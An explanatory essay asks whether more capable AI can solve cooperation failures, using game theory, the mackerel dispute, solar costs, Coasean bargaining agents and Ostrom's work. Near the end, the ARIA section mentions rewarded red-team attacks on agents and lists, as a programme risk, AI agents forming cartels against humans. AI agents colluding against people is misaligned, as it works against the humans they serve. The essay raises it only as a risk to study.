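# Can More Capable AI Help with Failures of Cooperation?

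## Problems of knowledge and problems of cooperation

A cooperation failure occurs when everyone would gain from acting together, and knows it, but no one has enough reason to do their part. Overfishing, climate change and arms races are the usual examples. A knowledge problem, by contrast, would go away if the right people had the right facts or methods. Artificial intelligence has become very good at finding facts and methods, so it is fairly obvious how it could help with knowledge problems. Its use for cooperation failures is much less obvious, and people who have thought hard about the question give quite different answers.

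Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease is almost purely a knowledge problem. Misfolded proteins destroy the brain, death usually follows within a year, and no doctor knows how to stop it. Patients, doctors, drug companies and health ministries all want a cure. If a laboratory published one, people would argue over its price and who should get it first, but the main obstacle would be gone.

The mackerel fishery of the Northeast Atlantic is in the opposite position. The governments that manage it get regular advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. In *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), ICES advised that fleets catch no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026. Catches exceeded the advice every year from 2010 to 2024, and the average overshoot since 2010 has been 39%. The spawning stock fell from nearly 13 million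 tonnes in 2014 to about 3 million in 2025, according to an AFP report published by Lecourrier.vn, *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026).

In December 2025, delegations from the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom noted the ICES advice and settled on 299,010 tonnes in the same sentence of their agreed record, which is in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. In June 2026, the same four and Greenland sent ICES the request that led to its *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026). In it, they wrote that the stock might turn out to be below safe biological limits and agreed that some fishing should continue anyway.

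### Incentives and shared goods

In a social dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. For example, when six friends split a restaurant bill equally, anyone who orders the lobster pays only a sixth of its price. So they all order it, and each spends more on dinner than they wanted to.

In a coordination game, each person wants to cooperate if confident that the others will. Nobody wants to stand alone on a wet pitch for Sunday football, but anyone who is sure the others are coming would rather play than stay at home. Individual and collective interests converge in such a game, whereas they diverge in a dilemma. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) treats this as the primary distinction in the subject. Groups generally find it easier to act together when these interests converge.

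A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from, such as the light of a street lamp. A household that never paid towards the lamp still benefits from its light. This is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. It is just as hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, but one person's use leaves less for others. Examples include the hot water in a shared house and mackerel in the sea. Garrett Hardin made the overuse of such resources famous as the "tragedy of the commons", and Elinor Ostrom documented communities that avoid it.

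A public good does not always pose a dilemma. If one household wants a street lamp badly enough to pay for all of it, the lamp goes up and the free riders do no harm. Whether there is a dilemma depends on how much each person privately gains from contributing.

### The public goods game

Economists study free riding with a simple laboratory game. Four people each hold 20 tokens. Each decides privately how many to put into a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each of them put in. A player's payoff is

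payoff = (e − c) + α × C / N

where e is the starting endowment (20), c is the player's own contribution, C is the sum of everyone's contributions, α is the multiplier (1.6) and N is the number of players (4).

If all four put in everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute and one does not, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24, and the free rider, who also kept the original 20, ends with 44.

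The table gives the payoff to one player, depending on how many of the other three put in all their tokens.

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by contributing nothing than by contributing all 20. Each token in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, but only a quarter of that, 0.4, comes back to the person who gave it. The giver therefore loses 0.6 per token, or 12 on 20 tokens. Universal free riding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own.

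The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. If the multiplier were below 1, contributing would waste tokens. If it were above the number of players, each token would return more than itself to the giver, so even selfish players would contribute. Adding players while the multiplier stays the same worsens the dilemma because the giver gets back less of each token. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version with the same endowment and multiplier among seven AI agents, which lowers the return to the giver from 0.4 to about 0.23 of a token.

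Suppose someone explains all of this, including the table, to the four players until they all understand it. They now know that each of them earns 12 tokens more if everyone contributes everything than if no one contributes, but also that each earns 12 more by keeping their own tokens, whatever the others do. The explanation doesn't change any of the payoffs, and a player who had been contributing out of confusion might even stop.

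Real people cooperate more than the payoffs alone would predict. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' summary of experiments with human players, contributions tend to start fairly high and then decline over repeated rounds. So at least some players start out caring about something besides their own tokens, or hoping that others do. Understanding the payoffs isn't enough to keep them contributing.

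### The stag hunt

A story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau looks similar but has a different structure. Four hunters surround a stag. If all four hold their positions, they catch it and each gets meat worth 32. Any hunter can leave at any time to catch a hare worth 20, but if even one leaves, the stag escapes through the gap and those who stayed get nothing.

Here a hunter who is certain that the other three will stay wants to stay too, because 32 is more than 20, and has nothing to gain by cheating. But a hunter who has doubts may well leave, since staying risks ending with nothing. The hunt has two Nash equilibria, one where everyone stays and one where everyone chases hares, and a group can get stuck in the worse one even if nobody is trying to exploit the others.

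A hunter does better on average by staying if the chance that all three others stay is above 20/32, or 62.5%. If the others are equally reliable and act independently, each must be more than about 86% likely to stay, which is a demanding standard for people who have never hunted together. Still, the hunters lack only assurance that the others will stay. They can believe someone who shouts "I'm staying", because a hunter who expects the others to stay has no reason to lie about it. In the public goods game, a promise to contribute is very weak evidence, because someone who plans to keep all 20 tokens would also like the others to hear it.

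It is often hard to tell from outside which game a group is playing. *Collapse of cooperation* (Østhagen, Spijkers and Totland, 2020), a study of the mackerel dispute, compares the general position of states that share a fish stock to an assurance problem. On that view, states mainly want to cooperate but worry that others will not, so a fairly limited organisation that provides assurance could be enough. Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars* instead calls the dispute a "tragedy of the commons", in which each state gains from extra fishing whatever its neighbours do, so a different remedy would be needed.

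### A test in four steps

One way to find out what a group lacks is to imagine removing the obstacles one by one, without putting any back, until the failure disappears.

1. Would people act differently if all of them had the facts?
2. Would they if they could also talk and bargain at no cost?
3. Would they if someone also enforced their promises?
4. Would they if, on top of that, nobody could stay out of the agreement?

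"The facts" here means facts about the problem, such as how many fish there are or how the payoffs work. They don't include what other people intend to do, which people learn by talking to each other.

If giving people the facts ends the failure, it was a knowledge problem. If ending it also takes free talk and bargaining, either the group lacked assurance or the obstacle was transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. Free bargaining removes the costs of finding and negotiating, but not of enforcing. If the failure continues despite talk but ends when promises are enforced, the group lacked commitment, meaning a promise backed by something that makes breaking it impossible or unprofitable. If enforcing promises doesn't end the failure either, the problem is people who never promise anything.

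The hunters in a stag hunt can solve their problem by talking. Talking is not enough in the public goods game, because after the four players agree to give 20 tokens each, each can still gain 12 by breaking their word. A notary could prevent this by collecting the tokens of everyone who signs the agreement. If all four sign, each gets 32. But if one player refuses, that player gets 44 and the three signers get 24 each. The three still have reason to go ahead, since they would have only 20 each with no deal, and the fourth can work this out beforehand. They might threaten to cancel the agreement unless everybody joins, but the threat isn't very believable, because carrying it out would leave each of them 4 tokens worse off. The agreement does not shrink further, because two signers alone would get only 16 each, which is less than they would have with no deal.

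Enforcing volunteers' promises raises the group's total from 80 tokens to 116, but reaching 128 requires that nobody can stay out.

### Driving, antibiotics and the climate

Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in September 1967. Every driver wanted to be on the same side as the others. Drivers could not have worked out which side that was by studying roads or cars, but they could learn it from an announcement of the date and hour of the change. After that, they largely kept to the new side without enforcement, because anyone who didn't risked a collision. Choosing a side of the road is close to a pure coordination game, in which the failure disappears once people can communicate.

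Antibiotic resistance is partly a problem of knowledge and partly a problem of cooperation. Every course of antibiotics gives bacteria a chance to evolve resistance, and resistant strains spread to people who never took the drug, so working antibiotics are a common-pool resource. Some overuse comes from ignorance. A doctor who cannot tell a viral infection from a bacterial one may prescribe antibiotics just in case, and a quick, reliable test would prevent some of those prescriptions. But a patient whose bacterial infection would clear up in seven days without treatment and in five with it can fully understand resistance and still want the pills, because the patient gains the two days while the added resistance harms everyone. Patients cannot bargain with all the other patients in the world, and if they could, they would have no way to enforce the deal. Prescription laws provide enforcement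 within a country, but resistant bacteria can still arrive from other countries, where pharmacies may sell the same drug over the counter.

Knowledge can be missing because no one has enough incentive to look for it. The search for new antibiotics is partly a knowledge problem, but it is also an incentive problem. Health services want to keep a new antibiotic in reserve for the worst cases, so its maker sells few doses and has little reason to pay for the search.

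Governments have known the main facts about climate change for decades, and they have met almost every year since 1995 to negotiate. But a country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut and shares the benefit with the rest of the world, like a player who puts tokens in the pool. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no penalty for a country that misses its target, and the United States has left it twice. Even if some countries agreed to penalties, these would not bind countries that refused to join. More knowledge could help if it showed where a dangerous threshold lies, since experiments on climate thresholds suggest that a known threshold can turn the problem into something nearer a stag hunt.

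### Several causes at once: the mackerel

The mackerel dispute involved problems of both knowledge and cooperation. The gap between 174,357 and 299,010 tonnes came from a disagreement about how many young fish to expect, according to the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), a body through which fishing companies and environmental groups advise the European Union. ICES's expert working group had based its forecast on the record since 2014. A second ICES group, which drafts the final advice, used only the years from 2017 on, when fewer young fish arrived, and this lowered the recommended catch. The working group had considered that option and found no scientific justification for it. The council objected to how ICES arrived at the lower figure, but not to the figure itself. Still, the four governments that adopted 299,010 tonnes could cite some scientific support for their number.

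Better data on young fish might settle that dispute, and Østhagen and colleagues suggest that agreement on the science could be a first step towards resolving the wider one. But agreement on the science would not be enough. Fleets were on course to land around 400,000 tonnes in 2026, according to *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), a report from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet. That is about 100,000 tonnes above even the higher figure.

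Iceland's position shows why. ICES estimated a 50% chance that the spawning stock would be below its critical limit in 2027 if fleets caught 174,357 tonnes, and a 57% chance if they caught 299,010. Iceland's share of the larger total, after swaps with its partners, is 10.5%, or about 31,000 tonnes. If the risk rises in a straight line between those two estimates, closing Iceland's entire mackerel fishery for the year would lower it by less than two percentage points. Icelandic crews would bear the whole cost of an improvement that everyone shared.

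The parties met in London in October and November 2025 and again in March 2026, when the talks made no progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026). The obstacle here is how to divide the stock. After the mackerel moved north into Icelandic waters in the 2000s, Iceland claimed in 2012 that 16% of the stock belonged to its zone, while Norwegian authorities put the figure at about 5%. Østhagen and colleagues found that strong domestic fishing interests lay behind the negotiating positions, and that every country expected to gain eventually by holding out. Bargaining that took no time or effort would help with some of this, but a lack of meeting time is not what keeps a negotiator who expects to win by waiting from agreeing.

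Bjørndal, Arnason and colleagues (2026) report in *Instability in International Fisheries Cooperation* that agreements on mackerel, herring and blue whiting in these waters have also frequently broken down, and that none of the three fisheries is now under cooperative management. The four-country deal runs through 2028, after which any party can leave on 12 months' notice.

Russia and the European Union also fish the stock but are outside the deal. The four signatories' final shares add up to 79.45% of the total. Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5%, so the five claims exceed 100% even without the EU, whose boats landed about 18% of the catch in 2024. In August 2026 the other members of the regional fisheries commission began to enforce a cap of 1,495 tonnes on Russian catches in international waters, and barred their own vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceed it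 (The Brussels Times, *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*, 2026). A conservationist told Inside Climate News that this was a quota grab, and it may be that as well as a sanction on an outsider.

There has still been some cooperation. The catch expected for 2026 is about half that of 2025. By September the spawning stock was just above the critical limit, which Havforskningsinstituttet attributes to the cut and a decent number of two-year-old fish. ICES roughly doubled its catch advice for 2027, to 352,938 tonnes. Partial restraint seems to have helped, as it does for the three signers in the public goods game.

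### Where more capable AI comes in

At the end of 2026, "more capable AI" means systems that can finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, that work alone or in large teams, and that have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such a system could probably improve the forecast of young mackerel, but even with a perfect forecast, Iceland would still bear the full loss from limiting its own catch. An answer changes incentives only when it changes the payoffs. A clean power source cheaper than coal would do this for the climate, and a multiplier above 4 would do it for the players with their 20 tokens.

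## The case that AI can solve cooperation problems

Optimists about AI and cooperation make three different arguments. One is that most failures to cooperate result from missing information, which AI is good at supplying. Another is that AI will help invent technologies that make doing your part cheaper than not doing it. The most ambitious is that AI agents will make bargaining so easy that people can use private deals to settle much of what they now leave to governments or never settle at all.

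### Missing information

When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, the Marines occupied one side of the island and the Army the other, and their radios were incompatible. An Army officer who wanted to reach a Marine counterpart had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg, in North Carolina. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* (Wentworth, 2019) gives this example alongside more ordinary ones. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars without telling the salespeople, who are then confused when customers call about them. A small company makes doilies that many Americans would happily buy, but it has no way of knowing who they are.

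Nobody in these stories gains by holding back. In the four-step test from the previous section, the failures would end at the first or second step, once people had the facts or could freely find and talk to each other. Wentworth sorts the obstacles into not knowing whom to talk to, having no channel to reach them, and using a different language or data format. Someone with dictatorial powers could solve the textbook problem of where two people should meet in New York, but those powers wouldn't help find customers for the doilies.

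The hardest cases are opportunities that nobody knows about. An econometrician may already have solved a statistical problem that a biologist is stuck on. Neither has reason to suspect this, so a third person has to look for the match. Among 300 million people there are about 45 quadrillion possible pairs, and any particular match may be useful only once. Wentworth's post isn't about AI, but an AI system that reads both literatures can search for such matches on a scale that no human go-between could, and can translate between the two vocabularies.

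Easier access to information could also make some old economic theory usable. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure called deferred acceptance. In a job market, every job seeker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps its favourite applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and so on until there are no more rejections. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. But everyone has to rank a great many options, which is more work than most people will do. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists (2025) expect agents to produce such rankings from a paragraph of plain description, or from what people do. An agent might notice, for example, that a house hunter keeps favouring places with large windows near a park.

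Wentworth offers an argument for the "usually" in his title, but no count of cases. He argues that people today deal with many more people than their ancestors did, and with each of them less often, so they have less time to learn what any one of them needs or can offer. A commenter objected that missing information is almost always mixed up with conflicting goals and a lack of trust, and that these cause the gaps in information. The radios may even be an example, since two services that each buy equipment to suit themselves have little reason to spend money on talking to the other. Wentworth answered that distrust and ignorance both grow when people interact less often, but that most real-world coordination problems would still go away if someone put the right two or three people in a room for a day.

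The governments whose fleets fish for mackerel have known for years whom they need to negotiate with, and their delegations keep meeting, but they still have no agreement that covers every fleet. Wentworth could well be right about most cooperation failures if we count every time a doily seller misses a customer. Overfishing and climate change are much rarer and larger failures, and they have persisted despite a great deal of discussion.

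### Making cooperation pay for itself

A new technology can end a dilemma without anyone having to trust or even talk to their neighbours. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) makes this case in *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*. Externalities are the costs or benefits of an action that fall on other people, such as the smoke from a neighbour's chimney. He argues that they usually fade only after someone invents a way to make the socially best choice cheap or privately profitable.

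The condition is simple to write down. Let c be what a cooperative act costs the person who does it, b what that same person gets back from it, and B what everyone together gets. There is a dilemma when

b < c < B

because the act is worth doing for the group but not for the individual. An invention that pushes c below b ends the dilemma, since each person then does better by cooperating whatever the others do.

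In the public goods game with 20 tokens, a player who contributes everything gets 8 tokens back from their own contribution. Suppose an invention let players add 20 tokens' worth to the pool for less than 20 tokens.

| Cost of adding 20 tokens' worth to the pool | Return to the giver | Giver's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | −12 |
| 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 |

Halving the cost would not lead a selfish player to contribute. At a cost of 6, all four would contribute without a notary or any agreement. So progress may do little for cooperation for a long time, then help a lot once the cost is low enough for selfish players to contribute.

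Tabarrok's main example is Pittsburgh, which ran on coal in the first half of the twentieth century and was filthy as a result. After decades of campaigns, the city passed a law in 1941 that required households to use cleaner fuels or special burners, but it put off enforcement until 1947 because of the war. Meanwhile, a pipeline brought natural gas to the area, and utilities' revenue from gas rose from $67 million in 1938 to $140 million ten years later. Railways replaced coal-burning engines with diesels. The number of smoky hours per year began falling before the law passed, although Tabarrok allows that the law may have contributed to the decline.

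He thinks it matters more that gas gave Pittsburgh cleaner air and more energy at once. Even a perfect agreement among the city's coal burners would have left them choosing between dirty air and too little energy. Technology has an advantage here over bargaining, which can only pick the best of the existing options.

His other examples include vaccines, petroleum products that replaced whale oil, and plastics that replaced ivory. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what justified the "most" in the title, since it would be just as easy to list problems that laws and social norms had solved, and nobody in the discussion knew of a systematic comparison. Tabarrok gives leaded petrol as a counterexample. A driver who pays for a catalytic converter gets back only a tiny share of the benefit of cleaner air, so c stays above b, and governments had to impose emissions rules. Technology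 can also lower the cost of the uncooperative act, as when better equipment for finding shoals of mackerel makes overfishing cheaper.

### The fall in solar prices

Solar power is probably the best-documented case of a cooperative act becoming the cheaper choice. The price of solar modules fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt over four decades, or by about 20% each time the world's installed capacity doubled, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. In 2024, electricity from new solar plants was on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). The agency's next cost report, by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, puts the average cost at $44 per megawatt-hour for new solar and $78 for new offshore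 wind.

Solar power is now often the cheaper option, so even a power company that doesn't care about the climate has a reason to build solar plants. For that part of its emissions, a country is choosing the cheaper supplier rather than deciding, like a player in a public goods game, whether to put tokens in a pool.

The comparison is with new fossil plants, though. Old coal plants are harder to beat on price because their owners have already paid to build them and only need to cover fuel and upkeep. Solar also needs storage to supply power at night. Dardour and colleagues report that the best sites combining the two can supply steady power around the clock for less than $85 per megawatt-hour, and that in many markets the main constraint is now the cost of borrowing.

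The more serious objection is that someone had to buy solar panels while they were still a bad deal. titotal, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that cheap panels took decades of publicly funded research and subsidies, mostly for environmental reasons. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) uses a model that splits the cost of a module into silicon, other materials, and expenses such as labour and electricity that depend on the size of the factory. It estimates how much each change in design or production saved between 1980 and 2012, when the cost of a module fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

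Until 2001, most of the fall in the cost of solar modules came from research, which led to more efficient cells, thinner wafers and less wasted silicon. Over the following decade, bigger factories were the largest single cause, accounting for 36% of the fall. A typical plant went from making about 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000. Firms could build on that scale because governments had created a market, for example with feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price to anyone who sells solar power to the grid.

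Jessika Trancik told MIT that policies of this kind accounted for about 60% of the overall decline. The estimate is rough because the data did not separate private from public research, so she and her two co-authors assumed an even split. But publicly funded research is collective action too, so a different split would do little to weaken titotal's point.

Cheap solar therefore involved its own cooperation problem. Early buyers paid high prices, and their purchases lowered costs for everyone who bought later, anywhere in the world. But this problem was easier than getting every country to cut its emissions, because a few governments could pay for most of it without a treaty. Other countries' free riding also served the purpose, since every country that buys cheap panels burns less coal.

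AI could probably do much of the research in a case like this one, and so reduce what governments have to spend before a technology can compete. It would help less with the cost reductions that came from scale, because even an excellent solar cell design doesn't provide the orders that justify building a 1,000-megawatt factory.

### The Coase theorem

Many conflicts have no foreseeable technical fix, and optimists hope bargaining can resolve them. They start from an idea of the economist Ronald Coase, which the Cato Institute (2021) illustrates with a hotel and a paper mill on the same river. Suppose the hotel earns $5 million a year if the river is clean and nothing if it is dirty, while the mill earns $3 million if it can pollute and nothing if it can't.

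If the hotel owns the right to the water, the mill would have to offer more than $5 million for permission to pollute. It can't afford that, so the river stays clean. If the mill owns the right, the hotel can pay it $4 million to stop, which leaves the mill with $1 million more than it would earn by polluting and the hotel with $1 million instead of nothing. The river is clean in this case too. According to the Coase theorem, when rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain their way to the most valuable use of a resource whoever held the right to begin with, although who held it strongly affects who ends up richer.

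Coase recognized that bargaining has transaction costs in practice. When a factory's smoke reaches thousands of households, these costs can easily exceed the gains from a deal. So the households make no deal and ask the government for a rule instead.

### A personal bargaining agent

Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) in a personal capacity. He proposes giving everyone an AI agent that negotiates for them all day, based on their preferences. Someone might, for example, tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or be willing to share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes to the trip. With such agents, deals far too small for people to bother with would become worth making.

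Krier takes his picture of the wider system from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at his company. In one of its examples, two people's agents try to book the same holiday flat for the same dates. One owner cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The agent whose owner wants the flat less gives way, and the other agent pays it in a virtual currency, which it can spend on something its owner wants more. Tomašev and colleagues call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which computer programs trade shares in fractions of a second.

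Krier's own best-known example is a delivery truck. It works roughly like this:

1. A family has a child with asthma, so its agent sets a high price for diesel fumes on its street. The neighbours' agents set prices of their own.
2. The truck's agent adds up the prices as it plans a route and compares the total with the cost of a detour.
3. If the street costs £2 and the detour £1.20, the truck goes around. If the street costs 80p, the truck drives through and the residents get the money.
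4. If a neighbour is in labour and has to reach a hospital, the agents drop the price to zero, or even pay other vehicles to clear the way.

The prices in step 3 are illustrative, but they show what Krier likes about the scheme. A ban would stop every truck, including those with no good alternative, while having no rule would let in trucks that could easily avoid the street. With a price, each driver weighs the harm to the street against the trouble of taking another route. Krier used to live in a part of London where residents had cars banned at certain hours, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. Under his scheme, a taxi could pay to drive through.

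He doesn't want to settle everything by willingness to pay. For questions such as what a neighbourhood should look like, he suggests the agents could switch to a democratic mode in which every resident's preference has equal weight.

Krier's largest claim is about groups. Suppose a factory could earn an extra $2 million by increasing its emissions, which would do $150 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $1.5 million in total. If the residents have a right to refuse, any total payment between $1.5 million and $2 million would leave everyone better off. But nobody hires a lawyer over $150, and if signing up each household cost the factory just $50, that would use up the entire $500,000 gain.

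In Krier's version, the residents' agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. At $1.75 million, each resident receives $175 for $150 worth of harm, and the factory is still $250,000 better off. If the harm were $250 each, the coalition would ask for more than the factory could pay, and emissions would not rise. Krier expects this to help poor neighbourhoods most. Companies find it easier to pollute a Brazilian favela than the Hamptons, partly because the favela's residents have a harder time organising.

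The arithmetic depends on residents reporting their harm honestly and on none of them holding out for more. Economists have proved that there are limits to what voluntary bargaining can achieve when people may misreport their harm or hold out, even if talking takes no time or effort.

### Dealing with holdouts

Krier takes holdouts seriously. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, the last one to agree can demand nearly all the profit from the project. Krier's first remedy is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the deal goes through, everyone gets the same payment. Krier argues that exaggerating is pointless because it can prevent the deal and doesn't raise the homeowner's own payment.

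This is true of most members but not all. If everyone has to agree and everyone gets the same amount, the payment can't be lower than the highest figure anyone entered. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. If they all enter those figures, the club asks for $60,000 each. But if the third owner suspects the developer could pay $75,000, it makes sense for that owner to enter $70,000 instead, and the other two will welcome the higher payment.

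For people who keep naming absurd prices, Krier suggests a tax on the price they claim, an idea from the economist Arnold Harberger. Someone who tried to block a project by claiming that their house was worth $10 million would pay tax on that amount. At 1% a year, that is $100,000, compared with $5,000 for a neighbour who claims $500,000, and the bluff costs more the longer it goes on. Krier would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose by it, including tenants whose rents stay high because housing wasn't built. Today those people are too scattered to have much influence, or may not even know that they are losing anything, but AI agents could work out their losses and represent them.

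These remedies would probably work better than the club alone, but they are less voluntary. A homeowner who plans to hold out has no reason to join a scheme that taxes holdouts, so some authority would have to impose it. Krier says the institutions built on top of the agents can be voluntary. That is true of the bargaining club, but it is hard to see how the tax could be voluntary.

### Krier's concessions

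Krier does not expect agents to replace the state. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court must be able to force it to. He hopes that agents' reputations and automatic escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, would settle most small cases. But he calls courts a non-negotiable role for the state, and his system also needs the state to define property rights.

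Bargaining also has to start from some assignment of rights, and agents can't choose one. Before anyone can bargain over noise, someone has to decide whether people have a right to make it or a right to quiet. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have already worked out and leave changes to democratic politics. He admits that the starting point can affect the outcome as well as who gets paid. For example, a poor farmer may sell the right to clean water cheaply because he needs cash this month. People also tend to ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

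Agents also can't bargain with someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen. Krier thinks the state should handle such dangers by forbidding some things, no matter what anyone would pay. He acknowledges that a government can break its promises because no higher authority can enforce them, which economists call the political Coase theorem problem. He thinks public records and automated audits would make it harder for a government to get away with this.

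That last concession matters a great deal for climate change and mackerel fishing, where the parties are governments and no court can force Iceland or Russia to pay. Krier's detailed examples all involve people and firms under a single legal system. He mentions disputes between states only as something that agents might help with one day.

He is more hopeful about inequality than some of the people he draws on. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he proposes public vouchers so that everybody can afford an agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They worry that this advantage could be larger than in human markets because agents would negotiate much more often. Shahidi and colleagues add that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price may rise with the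 stakes of the deal. A voucher might therefore not buy an agent that can negotiate as well as the factory's.

### From essay to economics and engineering

Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious than Krier about the consequences, but they share his premise that learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them are largely mental work, which AI agents may soon do for very little money. Standard theories of bargaining assume that people are impatient because their time is valuable. But an AI agent can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. It could begin negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead.

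Agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may not want to bring up maternity leave, because asking suggests they may be planning to have a child. If both sides commit beforehand to having their agents ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, the employer learns nothing from being asked.

Shahidi and colleagues don't conclude that people will be better off overall. Each person may have good reason to use an agent, but the result may still be bad for everyone, as when job applications become so easy to submit that employers receive too many to handle. A post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem adds that when some transaction costs fall, others become the bottleneck. People often find out what they want only by seeing what they get, so they have to spend time revising their instructions and checking the agent's work,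 and human time isn't getting cheaper.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying people to build some of the missing parts, through a programme with nearly £50 million in funding. *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out the plan, borrows Krier's example of the delivery truck and points out that nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. The programme concentrates on how agents can deal safely with strangers whose goals conflict with their own. ARIA leaves it to industry to make agents more capable and more faithful to their users, and thinks work on coordination can progress even before industry succeeds.

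Much of the plan concerns commitment, since ordinary promises fail in a social dilemma. ARIA wants agents to use cryptography or tamper-resistant hardware to bind themselves to future actions in a way that others can verify. For instance, a lender's agent could look at an applicant's financial history, make a decision, and then prove that it had deleted the file. A human loan officer can't prove that they have forgotten what they read. Agents might also inspect each other's code before they agree to anything, to predict how the other will behave. If such methods work, they could take over some of the enforcement that Krier leaves to the courts, at least for promises about what a computer will do.

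ARIA is funding open-source tools and basic theory, and is building an Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will earn rewards for attacking other teams' agents and exposing their weaknesses. The Arena is due to open in early 2027, so there are no results yet. ARIA's own list of the programme's risks includes agents skilled at cryptography forming cartels against humans.

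## The case that cooperation depends on institutions

Krier's bargaining agents need a court to make the trucking company pay and a legislature to decide who has a right to quiet. Many political scientists would say that these institutions are the hard part of cooperation. In their view, groups cooperate when they have rules they helped to make, can see whether others follow them, and can punish those who don't. An institution is a set of working rules together with the people who apply them, such as a parliament or a dozen farmers who keep their records in a notebook. AI could certainly keep the records, but it is much less clear that it could replace the people who apply the rules.

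### Hardin and Olson

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers of the journal *Science* to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow keeps everything the cow earns, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and each new cow brings in $100 but does $300 of damage. The owner bears only $30 of that, so it pays to add the cow. If all ten add a cow, each gains $100 and loses $300. Hardin concluded that the herders were locked into a system that would ruin them, and that the way out was coercion that most of them had agreed to.

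The economist Mancur Olson had already argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the problem gets worse as groups grow. In the public goods game, going from four players to forty cuts the giver's return from 0.4 of a token to 0.04. Olson thought a very small group might provide a shared good, since one member may gain enough from it to pay for all of it. He thought a large group would fail unless someone forced its members to contribute or rewarded them privately for it. He left open what would happen in medium-sized groups, which he defined less by headcount than by whether anyone would notice if a member stopped contributing.

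AI could help people notice what others in their group are doing. Four hundred households can't keep track of each other's water use on their own, but software could do it by reading their meters. This might make one of Olson's large groups behave more like a medium-sized one, where cooperation is possible but far from certain. Even small groups can struggle to cooperate, as the handful of governments that control most of the mackerel catch do, although they know roughly what the others are landing.

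### Ostrom's reply

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), who later won a Nobel prize in economics for this work, accepted that Hardin's herders would ruin their pasture if they never spoke and could not change the rules. But she objected that people who share a pasture often can talk to each other and change the rules. Unlike herders, the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma are in jail and so cannot change the district attorney's terms. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and colleagues, 2002) argues more generally that Hardin's logic depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under and the resource itself.

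Ostrom was also sceptical of the usual remedy of putting the state in charge. She imagined two herders who each earn 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. A government agency that fines every overgrazer 2 solves the problem, because overgrazing now earns 9 at best. But suppose the agency judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, so it fines 70% of overgrazers and 30% of those who hold back. When the other herder holds back, restraint then earns 9.4 on average and overgrazing earns 9.6. Both herders overgraze, and each ends up with an average of −1.4, which is worse than the 0 they would earn without the agency.

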